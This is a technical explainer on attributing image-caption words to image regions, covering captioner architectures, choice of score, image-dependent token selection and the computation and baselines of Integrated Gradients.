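# Explaining image captions with Integrated Gradients, attention maps and region maps

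## How a captioning model works and what an explanation of it can mean

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in writing, and a program that does this is called a captioning model, or captioner. The name also fits general vision-language models, which take images and text together, when someone asks them to describe an image. An early hope was that captioners would help visually impaired people follow pictures on the web. Captioners now also write training text for other models. For example, in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) used one of its earlier models to write fuller captions for images collected from websites.

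People who depend on a caption often want to know which parts of the image led to each word. A captioner may write "sofa" because the image shows one, or because it has already written "dog" and the dogs in its training photographs often lay on sofas. The caption is the same in both cases, so researchers usually try to tell them apart with a map that scores each part of the image. How to interpret the map depends on how the model gets from pixels to words.

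In an invented example, a captioner writes "a dog on a sofa" for a photograph with three regions: the dog, the sofa it is lying on, and the background. The numbers in the example are also invented.

### From pixels to probabilities

Every captioner has two parts, a visual encoder and a language model (Cornia, Baraldi and Cucchiara, 2022, *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models*). The encoder converts the pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), usually one for each part of the image. The language model, or decoder, uses those vectors to write the caption one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in the example every word is one token.

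At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the image and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole caption with tokens y₁ to yₙ is the product of these steps:

p(caption | image) = p(y₁ | image) × p(y₂ | image, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | image, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) built an early neural captioner directly on this formula in *Show and Tell*. They worked with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and ended every caption with a special stop token. If the successive words in "a dog on a sofa" have probabilities 0.6, 0.84, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and the stop token has probability 0.9, the caption has a probability of about 0.064, or a log-probability of about −2.76. A good caption can have a probability this low because many other sentences would describe the same photograph.

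Behind each probability stands a raw score called a logit. The decoder's last layer computes one logit for each vocabulary token, and a logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits after the first "a" are 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 2 for "sofa", and all others are too low to matter, the three probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

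To choose tokens, the model can take the most likely one each time, draw one at random according to the probabilities, or keep several promising partial sentences and extend them all, which is called beam search. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20 partial sentences. Keeping only one lowered their score by about 2 points on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with captions written by people. One model can therefore give different captions for the same image, so an explanation always concerns a particular caption.

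For that reason it helps to hold the wording fixed. In training, Vinyals and colleagues gave the model the true caption up to each point, rather than its own output, and scored it on the probability of the correct next word. Feeding a model a fixed caption and reading its next-token probabilities is called teacher forcing, and it works just as well after training. One can feed in "a dog on a", read the probability of "sofa", paint the sofa grey and read the probability again. A fall from 0.4 to 0.05 would suggest that the sofa region mattered for that word. A model left to write freely might caption the altered picture "a dog lying down", which has no "sofa" step to compare.

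Gradients measure the effect of much smaller changes. The gradient of an output score, such as the logit of "sofa", is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. A slope of 2 means that raising that number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. A 384 by 384 pixel colour image contains 442,368 numbers, and a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation used in training, gives the slopes for all of them. These slopes are accurate only for images very close to the actual one, so Integrated Gradients adds up slopes computed at points along a path from an uninformative image to the real one.

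### Regions, patches and visual tokens

The captioner in *Show and Tell* compressed the whole image into one vector and gave it to the decoder once, at the start. The decoder therefore had no separate representation of individual objects, such as a dog or a sofa. Later designs kept the parts of the image separate, but they differ in what those parts are and how the decoder accesses them.

Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, used an object detector called Faster R-CNN to draw boxes around the objects in an image. Each box became a vector of 2,048 numbers. The detector also predicted a label for each box, but the captioner did not use the labels. For every word, one recurrent network (a network that carries a running memory from step to step) gave each box a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A second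 recurrent network received the weighted average of the box vectors and produced the word. The captioner scored 3 to 8 percent higher, in relative terms, on the standard caption measures with these boxes than with a uniform grid.

This design assigns one weight to each object for each word, which is convenient for explaining captions. For the word "dog", one can look up how much weight the dog's box received. But the detector picks its boxes before the captioner writes anything, so a region it doesn't pick, such as a patch of wall, can never receive a weight.

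The next design dropped the detector. In *CPTR*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut a 384 by 384 pixel image into 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and gave them to a Transformer, a network that moves information between positions almost entirely by attention. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) also used patches in *BLIP*, a captioner that later work has often used. One reason they gave was that patches need less computation than a detector. Patch boundaries don't follow the outlines of objects, so the dog may cover eighty patches, and some of those will contain part of an ear and part of a cushion.

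The attention in these models follows the formula of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The position that is about to produce a word has a query vector q, and every position it can draw on has a key vector k and a value vector v. The attention weight on position i is

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where q·kᵢ is the dot product of query and key, and d is the length of those vectors. The result passed on is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If the scaled products for the dog, the sofa and the background are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A weight of 0.67 on the dog tells us how much of the dog's value vector went into the mix. It doesn't tell us what that vector contained or what later layers did with it.

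A Transformer also produces many sets of these weights, because it runs several copies of the formula in parallel, called heads, and stacks them in layers. The decoder of Liu and colleagues has 4 layers with 12 heads each, and in every layer the words draw on the patches through an operation called cross-attention. Each token therefore has 48 separate sets of weights over the image, whereas the model of Anderson and colleagues had one. Before the decoder runs, 12 encoder layers have already mixed information between the patches, so the vector at a sofa patch may carry a good deal of information about the dog. Cornia and colleagues turn to gradient-based attribution because, they say, the many layers and heads make newer captioners harder to visualise than the early ones.

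The third design adds the image to the input of a large language model, a network already trained to continue text. LLaVA, the model from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplies each image feature by a trained matrix to match the length of the language model's word vectors, which produces visual tokens. In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), visual tokens sit in the language model's context like any other token vectors, and the model writes its answer after them. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes this chain of encoder, connector and language model as the prevalent one, though cross-attention models remain a recognised family.

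In this design, the language model attends to the visual tokens, the user's instruction and the words already written as one sequence. Each head's attention weights add up to 1 over that whole sequence, whereas in the patch design's cross-attention they add up to 1 over the image alone. If 0.8 of a head's weight falls on the text at the word "sofa", the remaining 0.2 is divided among the dog, the sofa and the background.

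Most pipelines pass the language model the output of a single encoder layer, as *Where to Connect?* (2026) observes, but some recent models use several layers. Qwen3-VL merges each 2 by 2 block of image features into one visual token. It also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. Image information therefore enters at the input and at three later points, so a method applied only to the input tokens will miss part of it. DeepStack has no standard implementation, and *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine trained models with three distinct ones. In the original DeepStack, the later entries bring in higher-resolution crops of the image, whereas in Qwen3-VL they bring in features for the same grid from other depths of the encoder.

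### How much of the model one can see

The kinds of explanation possible depend on access to the model. Someone who has the model's weights can read every attention weight and compute any gradient. Li and colleagues released BLIP's code and models, so anyone can do this with BLIP. Having the weights may be less useful for the largest models, because the backward pass that computes gradients needs the whole network in memory. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5, a model that takes images and writes text, at a trillion parameters.

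An online service that returns probabilities along with its text doesn't expose gradients or attention weights. One can still grey out the sofa and measure the change in the probability of "sofa", provided that the service accepts a caption of the user's choosing, as teacher forcing requires. If the service returns only text, one can see only whether the caption changes, and a drop from 0.4 to 0.3 in the probability of "sofa" may leave it unchanged.

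*Interpreting vision and language generative models with semantic visual priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) divides explanation methods into white-box ones, which use the model's internal structure, and black-box ones, which use only its inputs and outputs. This division is standard, but it doesn't distinguish between access to the model's logits and access to only the finished caption. According to the paper, black-box explanations of single tokens usually track changes in each token's logit. A user who sees only the finished caption can't do this.

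The word "global" is also ambiguous. Cafagna and colleagues call an explanation global when it takes the whole caption into account, rather than one token at a time. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe SHAP, a widely used attribution framework, as a gold standard for *local* explanations, where "local" refers to a single prediction. Both usages are common in the field. An explanation of why one photograph produced "a dog on a sofa" is global with respect to the words but local with respect to the images, so "whole-caption explanation" is a safer name for it. A model-level explanation covers behaviour over many images, which no single map can show, even if it covers the whole caption. Such an explanation might show, for instance, whether the captioner tends to write "sofa" when a dog is lying on a bed.

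### The criticism of 2023

Cafagna and colleagues criticize two popular ways of explaining captions: Integrated Gradients with scores shown by region, and pictures of attention weights. They write that these methods "make assumptions about the inner workings of the model" and therefore "need to be specifically re-adapted to new systems". They add that the methods concentrate on tokens and "do not allow a comprehensive global explanation of the textual output", where "global" means the whole caption. They instead propose hiding parts of the image and measuring how far the meaning of the caption shifts.

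Cafagna and colleagues argue for these complaints but did not test them by running Integrated Gradients or attention maps on several captioners. Their experiments used one model, OFA, and compared two ways of dividing an image into regions, with the same black-box attribution method for both.

The complaint about assumptions is correct in that both methods need access to the model's internals, but they need different things from it. A gradient requires a score that varies smoothly with the input. Nearly every neural captioner meets this requirement once the image is in numerical form, although a detector's choice of boxes does not vary smoothly. An attention map requires knowing which layers and heads to read and which positions represent the image, and these details changed from one design to the next.

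An explanation method may need to be re-adapted when the captioning model changes. Going from boxes to patches means that each score refers to a patch instead of a box, and going from BLIP to Qwen3-VL changes where the image enters the decoder. Either change could take an afternoon of rewriting or require a new method, and the amount of work may differ between gradients and attention.

Cafagna and colleagues object to explaining single tokens because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine, an objection unrelated to access to the model. They also argue that a whole caption, unlike a token, has no number to explain. The first point seems right, but the second is doubtful, because teacher forcing gives the whole caption a log-probability (−2.76 in the example), and one can take its gradient like that of any other score. This score measures the probability of that exact wording.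 "A puppy on a couch" would describe the same photograph but receive a different score, so the disagreement is over whether a number tied to the wording can represent what the caption means.

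## Choosing the word and the score to explain

Every attribution divides a number among parts of the input, so the first step is to choose the number. For a caption, that means picking a word and then a score for it, such as its logit, probability, log-probability or lead over another word. The choice of score can change the map a great deal. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran Integrated Gradients on a text-only language model for 120 questions and compared how different scores ranked the words of the prompt. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

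### Logit, probability and log-probability

In the running example, the logits after the first "a" are 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 2 for "sofa". Suppose someone paints part of the photograph grey and computes the logits again. The table shows invented logits for three such edits and how far each score for "dog" falls.

| Part painted grey | New logits (dog, cat, sofa) | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | "Dog" minus "cat" |
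|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog's head | 4, 4, 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 2 |
| Whole dog | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 2 |

Removing the background lowers every logit by 1. The probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. But the logit of "dog" falls as much as it does when the head is removed, so a map of that logit would give the background and the head equal credit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove more generally that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing any of the probabilities. They therefore call an individual logit "meaningless" on its own. Their proof shows what could happen, but they also observe that logit gradients in ordinary image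 classifiers look structured and sensible, and much of their paper tries to explain why.

Logits have an advantage when the model is nearly certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a probability that rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The log-probability rises by only 0.01, but the token's logit has to rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay constant. A map of the probability or log-probability can therefore be almost blank for a word that the model is sure of. However, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that logit scales often differ between models. A logit drop of 1 may not mean the same in BLIP as in Qwen3-VL, whereas probabilities always run from 0 to 1.

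Probability and log-probability are more closely related. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so for a single image the two gradients rank the pixels identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients over a series of images, and p changes from one image to the next. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-probability, the same amount that a rise from 0.1 to 1 adds to the log-probability. Log-probability therefore gives more weight to the images where the word is still unlikely, which probably explains the low correlation of 0.47.

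The log-probability also has a comparison built in. Its gradient is

∇ log p(dog) = ∇z(dog) − Σᵢ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where z stands for a logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Whatever raises all the logits together cancels out, and the words that the model considers likely count most as competitors.

Papers disagree on which score to use. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, recommend probabilities for Integrated Gradients and suggest testing log-probabilities, but they argue mostly from the formulas. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods of this family did better with logits. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) also used logits when it applied Integrated Gradients to a vision-language model. For captions, log-probability seems the better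 default, because it stays the same when all words' logits shift equally and can be summed over the tokens of a word.

### Comparing a word with a rival

The last column of the table is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat", which is also the difference between their log-probabilities. It falls by 2 whether the head or the whole dog is removed, because in this example only the head distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the rest of the body supports both words equally. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logit differences partly because they control for anything that boosts both candidates.

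*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) develops this idea for language models. The method subtracts the score of a rival token, called the foil, from the score of the chosen token and computes the gradient of the difference. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", an ordinary gradient method usually gives most credit to the preceding word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". The credit moves to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

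They also tested the method on sentence pairs in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter, such as "teenagers" when the choice is between "themselves" and "herself". Contrastive scores matched that word better overall, while ordinary scores were not always better than random ones. The test used only text, but image evidence is similarly mixed, since part of what supports "dog" is evidence that the photograph shows an animal at all.

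What a contrastive map for "dog" shows depends on the rival word. "Cat" should bring out the head, and "puppy" might bring out signs of age. The model's second choice is convenient but often unhelpful in captioning, because it may be "brown", as in "a brown dog", and the map would then concern phrasing. When the captioner gets a word wrong, the correct word is usually the most useful rival. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with yes-or-no questions about objects. When a model wrongly answers "Yes", its method, EAGLE, scores the regions for "No" to find what prevents the right answer. The difference between two words' scores leaves out all the evidence the words share, so it is a poor way to check whether the captioner used the dog region at all.

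### Words split into several tokens

Captioners often write a long or rare word in pieces. The later pieces tend to follow from the earlier ones, so a map of a middle piece would mostly explain how the word is spelled. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer that names Leonardo da Vinci, in which the pieces "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci" keep nearly the same probability when the painting is blurred. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (Shen, Wu and Rajan, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes "Nintendo Wii console", and only the initial "N" and the final "console" depend on the image.

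It is safer to score the whole word than its first piece alone, because "d" might begin "dalmatian" as well as "dachshund". The word's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it. If "dachshund" comes out as "d", "achs" and "hund" with log-probabilities of −0.9, −0.2 and 0, the word has a log-probability of −1.1, or a probability of about 0.33. Adding raw logits does not give a meaningful score. A contrast between two words should start at the first piece that differs. If "snowboard" and "snowman" both begin with the piece "snow", that piece contributes nothing to the difference.

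### Finding the words that depend on the image

Some words leave almost nothing for an image map to explain. Xing and colleagues look for the others with a log-likelihood ratio. They feed the model its own answer twice by teacher forcing, once with the real image and once with a fully blurred one, and subtract:

LLRₜ = log p(yₜ | image, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | blurred image, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose a second captioner, more confident than the first, also writes "a dog on a sofa" for the photograph, with these log-probabilities:

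| | a | dog | on | a | sofa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Blurred image | −0.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |
| Ratio | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

"Dog" and "sofa" account for 7.0 of the total log-ratio of 7.3. The real image makes "dog" about 55 times as likely as the blurred one does, and "sofa" about 20 times as likely. "On" contributes only 0.2, but its map can look as definite as the one for "dog" if software stretches it to the full colour range.

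Xing and colleagues keep the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold and always drop the first token of the answer. The first token often reacts strongly to blurring, but they attribute this to its role in setting the sentence structure. The score to explain is the sum of the remaining tokens' log-probabilities given the real image, which is −0.6 for "dog" and "sofa". The selection needs only next-token probabilities for a fixed text, so it works with different captioners without any knowledge of their layers or attention heads.

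In tests on LLaVA-1.5, selecting tokens this way helped moderately. The tests used insertion scores, which measure how fast the output score recovers as image regions are restored in the order the map ranks them. On MMStar, a set of questions meant to require the image, the selected tokens scored 0.953, compared with 0.931 for keywords from an off-the-shelf tagger and 0.906 for the whole answer. On CV-Bench, another set, the whole answer scored slightly higher than the selected tokens, 0.967 against 0.965.

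Other measurements also show that image dependence is concentrated in few tokens. Shen and colleagues used heavy noise instead of blur and measured the relative change in each token's probability. Most tokens changed by less than about 25% in either direction, which the study counted as image-invariant. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, compared the next-token distributions with and without the image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the log-likelihood ratio averaged over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities with the image. On geometry and mathematics problems, a small share of tokens had high values, and numbers, verbs and adjectives had higher averages than function words.

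A word can have a low ratio and still be correct. Ye and colleagues found that hallucinated words in image captions, those naming things absent from the picture, depended less on the image on average than truthful ones. But when Shen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 photographs, most of the correctly named objects were also in image-invariant tokens. The words already written may be enough to predict an object that is in the picture. The ratio for "sofa" also treats "a dog on a" as given, so it leaves out any influence the image had on "sofa" through the word "dog".

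Sometimes a whole answer barely depends on the image. Xing and colleagues report results on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that a common visual encoder confuses. When the image was blurred, 25.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30% of their probability. A 30% loss corresponds to a total ratio of only 0.36. The share was 16.3% for LLaVA-OneVision, a later model, and 3.3% for Cambrian, which combines several visual encoders. These models were answering questions, and the wording of a question can give away more than a request to describe a picture.

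Xing and colleagues compared heatmap methods only on samples where every model showed a clear dependence on the image. These made up 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench, so their heatmap results apply to a favourable subset.

When the prompt and the image carry overlapping information, removing the image alone can understate its contribution. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how far the answer's log-probability falls after masking the image, the prompt, and both. It splits the joint fall using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders of removal. If the log-probability falls by 3 with the image masked, 2 with the prompt masked, and 9 with both masked, the image gets (3 + 9 − 2) / 2 = 5 and the prompt gets 4. The correction should matter less for a plain "describe this image",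 because that prompt contains little information about the objects.

### When the comparison with and without the image misleads

Chen and colleagues object that a with-or-without comparison uses only the word's probability with no image and with the full image. In between, the probability may rise as the first regions are added and fall as others follow. Suppose a captioner gives "bed" a probability of 0.3 with no image. Adding a wide cushion raises it to 0.8, a second cushion lowers it to 0.6, and an armrest, which completes the image, brings it back to 0.3. The log-likelihood ratio is 0, although each region changed the word's probability.

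Their alternative adds the regions one at a time, in an order that EAGLE finds by search, and sums how far the probability stands above its lowest point:

Iₜ = Σᵣ (pₜ after r regions − lowest pₜ after any number of regions)

The influence score for "bed" is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8. A word that stays at 0.3 throughout scores 0, which Chen and colleagues interpret as reliance on language habits rather than visual evidence.

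The objection is sound, but the score also has problems. Because the sum starts after the first region, a word whose probability jumps from 0.02 to 0.9 with that region and stays there also gets 0. This matters less with the 64 small regions that Chen and colleagues use than with three large ones. More seriously, the algorithm in their supplement measures the distance below the *highest* probability instead, and the two versions can disagree. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the first version gives 1.6 and the second gives 0.8. With 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the first gives 0.8 and the second gives 1.6.

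The influence score also takes much more computation. Ordering 64 regions requires 2,080 runs of the model, whereas the log-likelihood ratio requires two for the entire caption. For part of their evaluation, Chen and colleagues select "sensitive" tokens by masking the whole image instead. For most captions, it makes sense to start with the ratio and try adding a few regions separately before dismissing an object word whose ratio is close to zero.

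## Computing Integrated Gradients for one word

After choosing a word and a score, such as the log-probability of "sofa" after "a dog on a", the next step is to divide that score among the parts of the photograph. The simplest method, saliency, computes the gradient of the score at the photograph and uses each pixel's slope as its attribution. Cornia and colleagues tried saliency, Integrated Gradients (IG) and guided backpropagation on three captioners. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient at the photograph, but it passes only non-negative values backwards through the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.

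Saliency and guided backpropagation can both fail when the score has levelled off. Suppose a score depends on two numbers, a for the sofa's armrest and b for its cushions, each 0 when the part is missing and 1 when it is fully visible:

F(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

Either part alone is enough for the full score of 1. Both are visible in the photograph, so a + b is 2, and a slight change to a or b leaves F at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero and the map is blank, even though F would fall to 0 if both parts were missing. Guided backpropagation also gives zeros because there is no gradient to pass back.

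Researchers call this flattening saturation, and it occurs in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of the image classifier Inception V4 as a picture fades in from black. The output for the correct class rises early and then barely changes.

### The formula and its axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The attribution of input number i is

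IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α marks the position on a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the photograph (α = 1). With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The integral is the average slope with respect to input i along this line, and the factor in front is how much input i changes between the baseline and the photograph.

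In the sofa example, the baseline is (0, 0). The line from there to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where a + b equals 2α. Both slopes are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5 along the line. Each part changes by 1, so its attribution is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over m points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + αₖ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

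Sundararajan and colleagues place the points at αₖ = k/m, the far end of each interval. Another common choice is the midpoint. With four steps, the midpoints are α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average slope is exactly 0.5.

The formula printed by Cornia and colleagues swaps the input I₀ and the baseline I_b in the difference, so its factor is (I_b − I₀) and its path is I_b + α(I_b − I₀). With their all-zero baseline, that path runs from zero to the negative of the image. In the sofa example, the formula would give each part −1. Their text correctly describes a path from the baseline to the input, so the swap looks like a notation error, but the original formula is a better starting point for code.

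Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a model behaving oddly on altered images. Four of the axioms matter most for captions:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single number and have different scores, that number gets a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom gives zero to any number that the score doesn't depend on.
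- Implementation invariance: two networks that produce the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they work inside.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of their attributions, a property that becomes useful for whole captions.

Saliency and guided backpropagation violate sensitivity, as the sofa example shows. IG satisfies it because completeness implies sensitivity. If only one number changes, that number must account for the whole difference in score.

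Because IG is implementation invariant, its pixel attributions depend only on how the score responds to the image, not on whether the model uses cross-attention or visual tokens. This is directly relevant to the complaint by Cafagna and colleagues that such methods assume things about a model's inner workings.

The axioms give weaker support to the claim that IG is the only reasonable method. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove that other sets of axioms single out IG within a class of methods.

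Reasonable methods can also disagree. Suppose the score is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input. If we instead switch the numbers on one at a time and average over the two possible orders, each number gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

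### The procedure for a caption token

For the word "sofa" in "a dog on a sofa", the computation goes as follows.

1. Fix the preceding words. Feed the model "a dog on a" by teacher forcing and leave these words unchanged throughout.
2. Choose the score, for example the log-probability of "sofa", added up over its pieces if the model splits the word.
3. Choose the layer that will receive the attributions: the pixels, the features of detected boxes, or the visual tokens.
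4. Choose a baseline, run the model on it and record the score.
5. Interpolate between the baseline and the real input to make m blends.
6. Run the model forwards and backwards on each blend, average the gradients, and multiply the average by the input minus the baseline.
7. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with the difference between the two recorded scores. If they disagree, increase m.

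The first step fixes the words, so the map, like the log-likelihood ratio, leaves out any influence the image had indirectly through the word "dog". Yuan and colleagues include this indirect influence by estimating how much each token contributes to every later one and passing the image's contribution along from token to token.

If the blurred image is the baseline, IG divides a word's log-likelihood ratio among the parts of the image. The attributions for "sofa", for example, must add up to 3.0, the second captioner's ratio for that word. A word with a small ratio, such as "on", can still have large attributions on its map, because positive and negative values may cancel. A negative attribution means that moving that input from its baseline value to its real value lowered the score.

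### Pixels, boxes or visual tokens

Pixels are the natural inputs to attribute a word to when comparing captioners, since every captioner starts from them. IG then has to backpropagate gradients through the language model and the whole visual encoder, and it produces one number for each colour value of each pixel. A readable map usually requires summing these numbers over regions.

If the captioner uses an object detector, one can instead apply IG to the numbers that describe each box and add up their attributions to get one score per box. This takes little compute, but it can't show which part of a box mattered and, like attention over boxes, it misses any region the detector left out. The usual baseline, a vector of zeros, may not correspond to any picture.

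Visual tokens are a middle option, in which the gradients pass through the language model but not the encoder, and each token gets one score. Because the encoder mixes patches, credit for a token at the sofa's position may belong partly to the dog. Implementation invariance also applies only from the chosen layer onwards, so two captioners that turn the same pixels into the same words can have different visual tokens and therefore different maps. Cafagna and colleagues' complaint applies more strongly here, because someone has to find the right layer in each new model.

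There is little direct evidence on which attachment point works best. Cornia and colleagues applied IG to box features in captioners with a detector and to raw pixels in captioners with a patch-based encoder. They measured how similar each noun in the caption was to the label of the region with the highest attribution. The table gives these similarity scores, in percent, for captions of the validation images in COCO, a standard captioning dataset.

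| Captioner | Visual input | Saliency | Guided backpropagation | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | Boxes | 75.2 | 67.4 | 79.3 |
| SMArT | Boxes | 80.4 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| M² Transformer | Boxes | 80.7 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| Standard Transformer | Patches | 69.9 | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| SMArT | Patches | 70.1 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| M² Transformer | Patches | 70.1 | 67.9 | 69.6 |

Cornia and colleagues conclude that the patch-based encoder weakens the link between words and objects. The drop in scores could equally come from applying the methods to pixels and then summing noisy scores over boxes, since this changed at the same time as the encoder. IG also had no consistent lead over plain saliency. A high score shows that the top region has a label that fits the word, so a captioner that wrote "sofa" because of the dog should not score highly.

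*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode et al., 2026) compares IG with a method that hides parts of the input and measures the change in a robot's route. Between 42% and 52% of IG's top 1% of pixels fell inside areas that people had marked as important, compared with 48% to 66% for the hiding method. The paper suggests that gradients may fade over the long path back to the pixels and leave a diffuse map. This is a conjecture, and the paper's own formula takes the gradients at the token embeddings, which are closer to the output than the pixels are. The models may also have relied on areas that nobody had marked.

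### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys "a complete absence of signal". For image classifiers they used a black image. A near-zero score is harder to get with a captioner, because the words "a dog on a" make "sofa" fairly likely even without a picture. The attributions then explain only the difference between the word's score with the real image and its score with the baseline.

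The choice of baseline matters partly because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The table shows this factor for three invented regions, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Baseline | Black dog (0.05) | Grey sofa (0.5) | Pale wall (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −0.45 | 0 | 0.4 |
| White (1) | −0.95 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

A region that matches the baseline gets almost no credit, whatever its gradients are. The 2020 article on baselines gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts are not highlighted when the baseline is black. In the table, the black baseline removes nearly all of the dog's credit, and the grey baseline removes the sofa's.

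Black can also carry meaning. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejected a black baseline for photographs of skin because black is strongly associated with melanoma. A captioner might similarly treat a black image as a photograph taken at night. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that black images and random noise are unlike anything in most models' training data.

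A blurred copy of the photograph doesn't hide one particular colour, as a solid-colour baseline does. But it resembles the original wherever the original is smooth, so the map gives higher scores to edges and texture than to a plain cushion or wall. Weak blur leaves the dog's outline in the baseline, so the dog gets too little attribution, while very strong blur reduces the baseline to nearly a single average colour. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) changes the path as well as the baseline. Its Blur IG method passes through increasingly sharp versions of the photograph instead of fading from the blurred copy to the original.

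A mean baseline can be a single average colour or the pixel-by-pixel average of many photographs. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists the second kind among its options, along with a median image. Either kind hides objects close to the average. Users can also easily choose a mean baseline by accident, because many models subtract an average colour from the pixels and rescale them before processing. If the average is 0.48 and the scale is 0.27, black becomes about −1.8, and an all-zero input is a medium grey. Zero is the default baseline in Captum, a widely used attribution library, so someone who accepts the default after this preprocessing gets grey rather than black.

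To remove the instruction "describe this image" from the baseline as well as the picture, one can replace its words with the padding token, which models use to bring texts to equal length. This token isn't always neutral. In the Qwen2.5 models that *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested, it also marks the end of a text, and such marker tokens can become attention sinks, which draw a large share of attention regardless of content. For a map of the image alone, it is simpler to leave all the text unchanged.

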